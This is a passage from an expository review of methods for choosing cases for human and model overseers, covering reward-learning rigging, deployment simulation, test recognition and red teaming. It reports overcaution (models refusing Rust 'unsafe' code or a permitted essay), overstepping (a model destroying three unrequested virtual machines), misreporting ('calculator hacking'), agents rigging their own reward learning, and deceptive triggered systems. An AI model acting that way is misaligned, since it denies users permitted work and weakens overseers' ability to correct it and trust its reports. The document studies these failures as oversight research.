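Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models the full OpenAI specification and had them assess responses from five OpenAI models by majority vote. All five responses failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. If the specification were clear, one would expect fewer such failures when the models disagreed, because varied responses are more likely to include an acceptable one. A failure by all five suggests that the rules conflict. In some cases, helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume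 good intentions.

Disagreement is still only a rough filter. All five responses passed for 17.9% of the requests with strong disagreement. One user wanted instructions for building self-defence tools. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer means of self-defence while others offered no alternative, and the specification did not distinguish between these responses. Disagreement can also come from a model's error. Some larger models refused to write code with Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of that programming language, while smaller ones wrote it.

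A hard case is more useful to someone revising a rule book than it was to Bıyık and colleagues' robot, because that person can rewrite the rule so that the next overseer knows what to do.

### What model disagreement misses

Looking for disagreement among models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the refusal breaks the specification's rule about presenting any point of view and conflicts with a closely related example in the document. Because the models behaved alike, a search for disagreement would rank this request near the bottom.

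The set also has few requests about serious biological or chemical risks, where the stakes are highest, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to produce them. The coding company could have the same problem if its question-writing model refuses to describe a realistic attack on a database.

The failure rates also depend heavily on the judges. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and o3 only 35.5%, and pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of them. In the group with the highest disagreement, all five responses failed on 9.7% of requests when a majority of judges had to fail each response, and on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues read examples of the judges' disagreements and traced most of them to different readings of the rules. This supports their view that the document is ambiguous, but it leaves the number of real faults uncertain.

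### Putting generated conflicts to people

For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. The scenarios varied the right, the severity of the limit and whether there was an emergency. Invented cases are useful for this kind of comparison because real cases seldom differ in just one respect. A model judge confirmed that the scenarios limited the intended rights and that the severe ones were recognisable as severe. People also judged a small sample of the scenarios.

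Samway and colleagues kept the scenarios general by always calling the actor "the government" and those affected "people". But someone judging a curfew may want to know which government imposed it and on whom. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios on a five-point scale. None of the 11 models differed significantly from them when using the same scale, but nine did when answering in free text, and most of those nine endorsed the restrictions more often than the people had. With so few people and scenarios, the comparison on the scale could easily have missed real differences.

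*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) covers far more people but only ten scenarios. Each sets two of five values against each other, such as helpfulness and respect for a user's autonomy. The 1,649 participants saw every scenario twice, with the options in opposite order, so the researchers could separate a preference for a value from a habit of picking the option on the left. The 27 models also received 20 machine-written paraphrases of each scenario. People saw only the original wording, so the study doesn't show how much the wording affected their answers.

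Generated cases could also help people write the rules. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a model received two versions of a policy and wrote short scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. A clear verdict on such a scenario favours one version over the other, so the question is efficient in the same way as a step of bisection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes showing model-written examples to members of the public who deliberate on a constitution for an AI system, so that they can reason about how a principle applies as well as whether they like it. The coding company could combine these ideas by having its overseers judge only cases on which two drafts of its deletion policy differ.

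### When the questioner gains from the answer

A system that chooses the questions has some control over what it learns. This is most dangerous if its reward also depends on the answers, for example if the coding assistant writes the questions used to train its own reward model. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it.

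In their example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent, whose answer is final. A child who has learned to value banking will get a reward of 10, and one who has learned to value medicine will get 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. If the child already knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing new from her answer, but it determines which reward function applies.

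Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Let π be the agent's policy, h a possible history of actions and answers, and R a reward function. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R,

is the same for every policy π. The child's process fails this condition, because one policy leads to the banker's reward function and another to the doctor's.

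An agent may even give up reward to rig the outcome. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1.

The coding assistant could do something similar without saying anything false. It could describe a deletion as removing a table that no program uses, or as losing records that someone may later need, and both descriptions may be true. If the overseer would accept the first and reject the second, and the assistant completes more tasks when it is allowed to delete freely, it gains by submitting the first. It gains even though the overseer answers honestly and nobody alters the stored verdict.

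An agent can also gain by leaving a question unasked. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid world in which money gives the banker's reward of 10, a stethoscope gives the doctor's reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. In one version, both parents would recommend medicine if asked. Until the agent asks, it counts both careers as equally likely, so it values the money at half of 10, or 4.9 after one step. Asking would make the money worthless to it, so it takes the money without asking and ends up with −0.1 under the correct reward function. A company can expect the same behaviour from an assistant that treats every action without a verdict as half acceptable.

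Armstrong and colleagues also show that making a learning process unriggable is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The process is unriggable because the chance that the learned reward favours white is one half either way. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

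They therefore define a stronger condition, that the process be uninfluenceable. This means the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Bisection meets this condition when the overseer has one fixed cut-off and the program treats unasked questions sensibly, because the program then finds the same cut-off whatever order it asks the questions in. It fails the condition when the overseer's verdict depends on how the program words a case or which cases came before.

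To fix this, Armstrong and colleagues define the correct reward as the one a fixed default policy would have learned. If the default is to ask the mother, the reward is whatever she would say, and asking the father instead doesn't change it. In the grid world where she recommends banking, an agent using this definition went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The ordinary agent earned 9.5 because it first walked over to ask, even though the answer gave it no new information.

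For the coding company, the default could be a list of questions, or a rule for choosing them, that someone other than the assistant fixes in advance. This makes later corrections harder, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Whether people would notice

Li and colleagues tested whether interacting with GPT-4 influenced people's answers. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had interacted with GPT-4 with the share among people who had only written a description. The two shares were close, and they concluded that the interaction had not shifted people's answers.

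They reported no statistical test, and the groups were small. For stealing bread, 91 people had interacted with GPT-4 and 30 had not. On a question that splits people evenly, chance can produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points between groups of that size. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out in the group percentages. GPT-4 also had no incentive to elicit particular answers. The plot makes a large, general shift from a five-minute conversation unlikely, but it doesn't show how far a questioner with such an incentive could shift people's answers.

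In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Only 9% of these justifications mentioned the switch, and 39 of the 50 people never mentioned one. One participant chose a reply about the link between Venus and the devil, then praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

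The 91% of switches that went undetected is not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary annotation nobody switches the replies and the company stores the original choice. The measure was also strict, since a justification that only criticised the displayed reply did not count as detection. By a looser standard, which included a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Wu also switched answers, whereas an assistant rigging the results would choose the questions. Still, people who fail to notice a reversed verdict a moment after giving it will probably also miss a slow change in their standards over a run of slanted cases. Wu cites earlier experiments with pictures of faces in which switched choices carried over into people's later choices.

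Model overseers have a different weakness, which is that they can be swayed by what they are told. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their bare choice, some relied on what they were told, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective, and the typical model gave in about 91% of the time when Wu correctly named its choice but called the other reply much better. If the text of a generated case reveals which verdict its writer prefers, a model overseer may give that verdict.

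Wu also measured how much wrong verdicts damage a reward model. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a company could easily overlook. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse replies halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. A program that searches for the decision boundary produces mostly pairs with small differences, so an influence on those verdicts would be especially harmful and hard to detect.

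### Separate writers and random audits

The most direct protection against rigging is to keep the assistant from writing its own questions. A separate writer that isn't rewarded for the answers has no reason to favour any of them, though its questions can still reflect its habits. Zhang and colleagues found that their three question-writing models had different styles and leaned towards different topics, so they divided the work among all three.

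Another model can check for slant. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), model judges assessed whether the two sides of each generated value conflict really conflict, whether both are about equally defensible, and whether the wording favours one. The researchers discarded cases that failed. But GPT-5 both wrote and judged cases, and all the other models also came from OpenAI, so a slant they share could pass every check. A judge from another developer would be more independent, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

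People can estimate how many faults remain by auditing a random sample of the questions. If a share q of a large question set has a fault that an auditor would recognise, the chance that n randomly chosen questions include no faulty ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore takes 59 questions if 5% are faulty, and about 300 if 1% are. The sample has to be random because a model that picked which of its own questions to audit could pick its best ones. Auditors should also have to name any missing fact that would change the verdict, since quick readers tend to fill such gaps without noticing.

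Even a perfect audit of individual questions can miss a slanted set. Ten cases in which an unrequested repair did no harm may all be realistic and complete, but the set is slanted if it includes no case in which a repair broke something. To detect this, an auditor has to compare whole sets, for example by counting how often each kind of outcome occurs.

The company could also test for influence by randomly assigning overseers to one of two question writers and then giving everyone the same final cases. It would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points on one evenly split case. Those 780 verdicts would use most of the budget of 1,000.

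In a version that takes less work, the company trains one reward model on each group's verdicts, runs both on the same logged sessions, and has people judge only the sessions on which the models disagree. Neither writer chose those sessions, so neither could have slanted them.

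## Selecting cases from real use

Taking cases from logs keeps a question writer from slanting them, but someone still has to choose which logged cases to judge, and that choice can also distort the results. Suppose the company has logs of 100,000 coding sessions, and its overseers have time to judge only 1,000 of them. If they could judge all 100,000, they would reject 1,690.

### Random samples and informative ones

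To find out how often the assistant fails, the company can sample uniformly, so that every session is equally likely to be drawn. The 1,000 sessions will include about 17 failures. Over many such samples, the estimates would average to the true rate of 1.69%, but a single estimate can easily be off by 0.8 percentage points. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that uniform sampling is unbiased but that its estimates typically vary a lot when the budget is small.

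To train a classifier or a reward model, the company would usually prefer informative sessions to typical ones. Pool selection then follows the loop from Lewis and Gale's experiment. In each round, the company scores and ranks the unlabelled sessions, has an overseer judge the top ones, and retrains the model on all the verdicts so far.

Uncertainty sampling gives the highest scores to sessions where the current model is least sure of the verdict. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 sessions selected this way turn out to be failures. The company would learn far more from them about where the overseers draw the line than it would from 17 failures, although for some rules even the best choice from a pool saves little labeling. But if the company reported a failure rate of 45%, that figure would be about 27 times the true rate.

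*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the selection usually raises the measured error because it favours cases that are difficult to predict. In training, this can be harmless or even useful, because an overfitted model looks better on its training data than it really is, and the surplus of difficult cases partly offsets that. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) likewise found that the bias sometimes helped models generalise. Nothing offsets the bias in a test result, and *Active Testing* (2021) calls it far more harmful for testing than for training.

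### Clips of an agent's own behaviour

In an early example of pool selection in AI alignment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. While an agent practised, a program cut its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to a person in pairs. The person chose the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not be compared, in which case the program discarded the pair. The answers trained a reward model, which was then used to train the agent.

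People needed three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no scoring rule, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

The program drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it showed. Three reward models predicted which clip in each pair the person would prefer, and the program showed the pairs for which their predictions differed most. In tests with simulated verdicts, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks. They called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Bıyık and colleagues later did.

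The timing of the verdicts also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on the agent's clumsy early play and could not properly score its later play. Encountered cases always come from a particular version of a system. A company that trains its assistant on verdicts about last year's sessions may be correcting mistakes the assistant no longer makes and leaving new ones unjudged.

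### Weighting the selected cases

The company can look for failures and still estimate how common they are if it knows how likely it was to select each session. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions as suspicious. The overseers judge 500 random sessions from the flagged group and 500 from the rest. They reject 150 flagged sessions and one unflagged session. The raw failure rate is 15.1%, about nine times higher than the 1.7% the company gets when it weights each group by its size.

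Importance weighting corrects this with the formula

estimated failure rate = (1/M) · Σ ℓ(x) · p(x)/q(x).

M is the number of verdicts, and the sum runs over the judged cases. ℓ(x) is 1 if case x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how often the case occurs in real use, and q(x) is the probability of picking it on a given draw. In the pool, every session has p = 1/100,000. Half the draws go to the 5,000 flagged sessions, so each has q = 1/10,000 and a weight of 0.1. Each unflagged session has q = 1/190,000 and a weight of 1.9. The estimate is (150 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/1,000, or 1.69%.

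Its typical error is about half that of a uniform sample of the same size. With uniform sampling, the company would need about 3,500 verdicts to get an error that small.

The correction works because the exact bias in a sample is known when the program sets its own selection probabilities, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. If the program always takes the top-ranked sessions, the others have zero probability of being selected, and no weighting can make up for their exclusion. The selection therefore has to be partly random.

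If a program draws without replacement and updates its scores as it goes, the weights become a little more complicated. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, give the case chosen on draw m the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability with which the program chose that case from those remaining. When all the remaining cases are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in a uniform sample. Berrada and colleagues used a second language model to predict where the tested model would do badly, and made those cases more likely to be selected. On text-classification tasks, this reduced the error of the estimates by 32% on average compared with uniform sampling. The second model could be a tenth the size of the tested one.

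The method did poorly in one of their comparisons, and they traced this to many wrong labels in the dataset. The coding example shows how this can happen, since one mistaken rejection in the unflagged group moves the estimate as much as 19 in the flagged group. A company that uses weights should therefore have a second overseer check the failures with the largest weights.

Using most verdicts on suspicious cases may also be a mistake. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) builds on a classical rule from survey statistics that sets each group's share of the sample in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the coding example, this rule assigns only about 350 of the 1,000 verdicts to the flagged sessions. The unflagged group has few failures, but it is so large that uncertainty about it matters more.

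The formula usually fails for a wholly invented case because nobody knows p(x). Suppose a language model writes a session in which a contractor orders the deletion of a customer table. The company may be able to calculate q, how often the model would write such a session, but not how often contractors give such orders. If one session in 2,000 in the logs involves an order from a contractor, the company could give that weight to a group of invented contractor sessions. But it would then be assuming that the invented sessions fail as often as the real ones, which is what it set out to test.

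### Replaying conversations with a new model

Before a release there is a further problem, because the new model has no logs. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation borrows the situations from the previous model's logs:

1. Draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
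4. Use a fixed grader for each known kind to estimate how often it will occur after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and false statements about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading, before and after release, so a fault it always overlooks would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

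They compared the simulation with two other forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard set of hard tests. OpenAI had also taken these prompts from real traffic, selecting them because earlier models had responded badly to them. The second comparison is therefore between typical and hard real cases, and it does not directly test how well invented cases would have predicted the same rates.

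Selecting hard prompts can greatly inflate a failure rate. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence, but in real traffic 13.7 of 100,000 replies broke the same rule, a rate over 1,000 times lower. OpenAI doesn't present the higher figure as an estimate of real use, but a developer might still hope that if a new model does worse on the hard prompts, it will also do worse in use.

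| What was forecast | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 right | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 right |
| Direction of change, where it changed less | 8 of 14 right | Hard prompts: 9 of 14 right |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, categories with hard prompts | Better in 6 of 9 | Hard prompts: better in 3 of 9 |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, all categories | Better in 11 of 20 | Previous model's rate: better in 9 of 20 |

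The simulation clearly did better on the larger changes. In five of the 13 cases it was right and the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any hard prompt, so those prompts could not indicate the direction of the change. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

### How accurate the forecast rates were

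Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The real rates ranged from under one to over 300 per 100,000 replies, so a method can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing common problems from rare ones. The correlation would also stay the same if every forecast were ten times too high. The median error is more useful, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports it as 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

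Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed counts. On average over the 20 categories, the simulation scored no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would not change (p = 0.66). They point out that the simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but it had the smaller error in only three of the other nine. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories picked because they changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which these will be.

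The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated surroundings. The surroundings accounted for most of the largest errors. Without that mismatch, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed it.

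They had registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before GPT-5.4's release. They revised the forecasts afterwards, but before looking at the real results. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. The corrections reduced the simulation's wins over the hard prompts from eight of nine categories to six. They no longer present that comparison as a confirmed prediction.

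OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so that any bias they share cancels out. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. To find out how far to trust its forecasts, a developer has to keep an old version of the method running long enough to test it.

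### Whether a model recognises the test

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100%, depending on the test |

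Judging by its reasoning, the detector seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of its false alarms on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The detector always recognised SWE-Bench, a coding test built from real problems in open-source projects, so a real origin is not enough to make a case look like ordinary use.

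A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, for mentions of testing. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming. Developers also try to make staged tests look more realistic, but replayed conversations have the advantage that real users wrote them.

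### Sessions that use tools

A coding assistant is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, servers and earlier commands. The company could keep a logged session up to the request for a one-column change and let the new assistant continue from there. But if the assistant then ran a migration on the customer's live database, the test would cause the harm the company was trying to predict.

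Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a database of past commands and their results
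- read-only access to network services

A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated, shown in random order. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the rate expected from guessing. An experienced developer might notice flaws that the judge, a language model, missed. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use, which supports a forecast better than a realistic appearance does.

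With GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, simulated sessions passed as real 42% of the time. The simulation predicted an increase in serious misbehaviour over GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. In one real session, a user had authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. An overseer can learn from such a case even if nobody would have thought to invent it.

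For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its employees' sessions differ from those of outside users, so the figure is mainly evidence about internal use. The graders also relied on the chain of thought, where the card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that has become harder to detect, although Astra also did better on several tests of its actions.

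### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample reveals little about failures that hardly ever happen. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the company would need to sample about 30 million. Yet a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures in that time. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The limit is much higher if people judge only 1,000 sessions, because a random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a failure only if at least about 0.3% of sessions contain one.

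The grader also has to recognise the failure. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations and the grader raises a false alarm once in 100,000, a million conversations will produce, on average, about ten false alarms and 0.1 real failures. Williams and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.4 had brought no new kind of misalignment to ChatGPT at a rate above about 3 in 100,000. This assumes that their automated search finds every new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They found that the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this check was retrospective and covered only one, fairly common behaviour.

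Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it, as in importance weighting. Suppose all the one-in-10-million failures occur in an identifiable 1% of conversations. The failure rate within that group is one in 100,000, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 300,000 replies from the group, a hundredth of the earlier number. But someone has to identify the group in advance, and if failures also occur elsewhere, the sample may miss them.

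### A public pool for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the same method by applying it to WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting their anonymised chats be published.

New models wrote the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful for estimating roughly how common a problem is, but are weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

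In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined where the public data fell short. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A company that wanted outsiders to check its coding assistant would need to publish coding sessions, with the consent of the developers involved.

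Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average forecast error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But forecasts of how often models concealed their uncertainty became much worse, presumably because a grader can't tell that a model hid its uncertainty without knowing what it was unsure about.

They also compared WildChat with invented cases. A GPT-5.4 judge assessed replies by 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that test for serious misalignment. The two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs. Everyday chats might reveal a general tendency that also shows up when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores might depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. Sheahan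 and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Either way, similar rankings don't mean that Petri's scores could predict how often a failure occurs in use.

### What the logs leave out

Logged conversations can contain personal information that users didn't mean an overseer to read. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only aggregate figures. For the main forecasts, it also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. These limits protect people but also change the sample. Temporary chats about an illness, for example, had no chance of being selected, so weighting the sample can't make up for their absence.

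The conversations people have also change over time. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to the deployed system may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that using only the most recent conversations would probably have been better. Their simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but a one-reply test can't show how users respond to the new model or what they ask it next.

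Old traffic is least informative about new abilities. People ask for what they believe a system can do, so the logs of an assistant that edits only local files will contain few requests to manage cloud servers. If the company gives the next version access to those servers, it can replay all 100,000 sessions without seeing the assistant decide whether to shut one down. Someone will have to write those cases for the first release with server access. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the forecasts would hold after such a jump in what a model can do.

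## Red-team prompts and staged scenarios

The company could test how the next version of the assistant will handle cloud servers by asking people to try to make it fail. One of them might pose as an engineer who wants all idle servers deleted by midnight, when one of those servers holds the only copy of a customer's data. In this process, called red teaming, a searcher (a person or a model) invents an input, the system responds, and a judge labels the response. The developer then trains the system on the failures or reports them.

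Red teaming is a kind of membership query synthesis in which the searcher invents only part of the case and the system supplies the rest. A red-teamer looks for anything the system does that the overseer would reject, whereas bisection looks for cases near the decision boundary. The best red-team finds can therefore be easy to judge. For example, it doesn't take many people's opinions to decide whether the assistant should have deleted the customer's only copy.

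### Catastrophes that have not happened yet

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) is an early argument for having overseers judge invented cases. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano assumes an oracle that decides whether an event is catastrophic, for example a quality analyst who reads a transcript of what the system observed and did. As in ReQueST, the events can be imaginary, so training can begin before the system has acted. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle.

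The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them. A reader's comment on the post explains that judging only the outcome would set an impossible task, since no training can prevent the loss if a disk fails whatever the assistant does.

With unlimited queries, the developer could run the system in every possible environment before each real episode. If a run ended in catastrophe, the developer would add its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections, but searching every environment is infeasible because just fifty yes-or-no details allow about 10¹⁵ environments.

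As a practical substitute, Christiano proposed training the system through games against an adversary, a second program that plays the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Both programs learn from the games, and the system proceeds to a real episode only after it has survived N games in a row. Christiano hoped that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either, but saw serious problems with this approach and did not expect it to work on its own. Because people may not recognise the harm a powerful system does, Christiano wanted people and AI systems to judge together, as a team more competent than the system in training.

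### Situations nobody can write out

Some inputs are too hard for any adversary to construct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the example of a deceptive system that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. The system can quickly check a proposed pair of factors, but an adversary would have to find them to write the input. The system would therefore pass every test and might still misbehave once somebody published the factors.

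Hubinger builds on a proposal by Christiano to let the adversary describe a situation without writing it out. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair description. "Inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone" is not, because avoiding failure on such inputs is impossible by definition. If D is a description, Hubinger estimates the danger it points to as

P(D is true of a case in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given D).

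Suppose one coding session in 2,000 contains an order from a contractor to wipe a database, and the assistant would wrongly obey 10% of these orders. It would then wrongly obey such an order in one session in 20,000. Weighting by how often a situation occurs also makes it less important to decide which invented situations are fair, since an absurd one gets a probability near zero.

The second factor is hard to estimate when nobody can produce an input to run. The overseer then has to estimate it from the system's internals, using inspection tools that a deceptive system can't fool. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a strengthened version of the system, with people involved at least at the start, so a bad system could corrupt its own oversight. Hubinger proposes this as a research agenda and does not report training a system this way.

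### Keeping injuries out of stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training with human labels on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that injured someone. The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues then collected examples meant to fool it:

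- Contractors wrote 1,492 from scratch, of which labellers judged 46% to contain an injury.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased earlier attacks into 12,514 more, 21% with an injury.
- Contractors edited existing violent examples into 4,904 new ones, 62% with an injury. A tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The classifiers in the final comparison all had training sets of the same size, so each invented example replaced an ordinary one. About 11% of the last classifier's training examples were invented, and contractors took roughly twice as long to fool it as to fool the first classifier.

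On ordinary stories, the invented examples made no measurable difference. Labellers found 2,447 injuries in 100,033 randomly chosen continuations, and the first and last classifiers each missed two. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100,000 continuations would still contain an injury after the first classifier had filtered them, and about 2 in 100,000 after the last. They would have needed about four million labelled continuations from each filter to establish a difference that small. The first classifier was so reliable partly because it was cautious enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless continuations, which hardly affected how people rated the stories.

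Training on invented cases made the classifier harder to fool with invented cases, but nobody could tell whether it helped with typical ones. Ziegler and colleagues thought unlikely inputs were worth using anyway. They let contractors write sentences that the story generator would almost never produce, because a future system might deliberately look for weaknesses in its filter.

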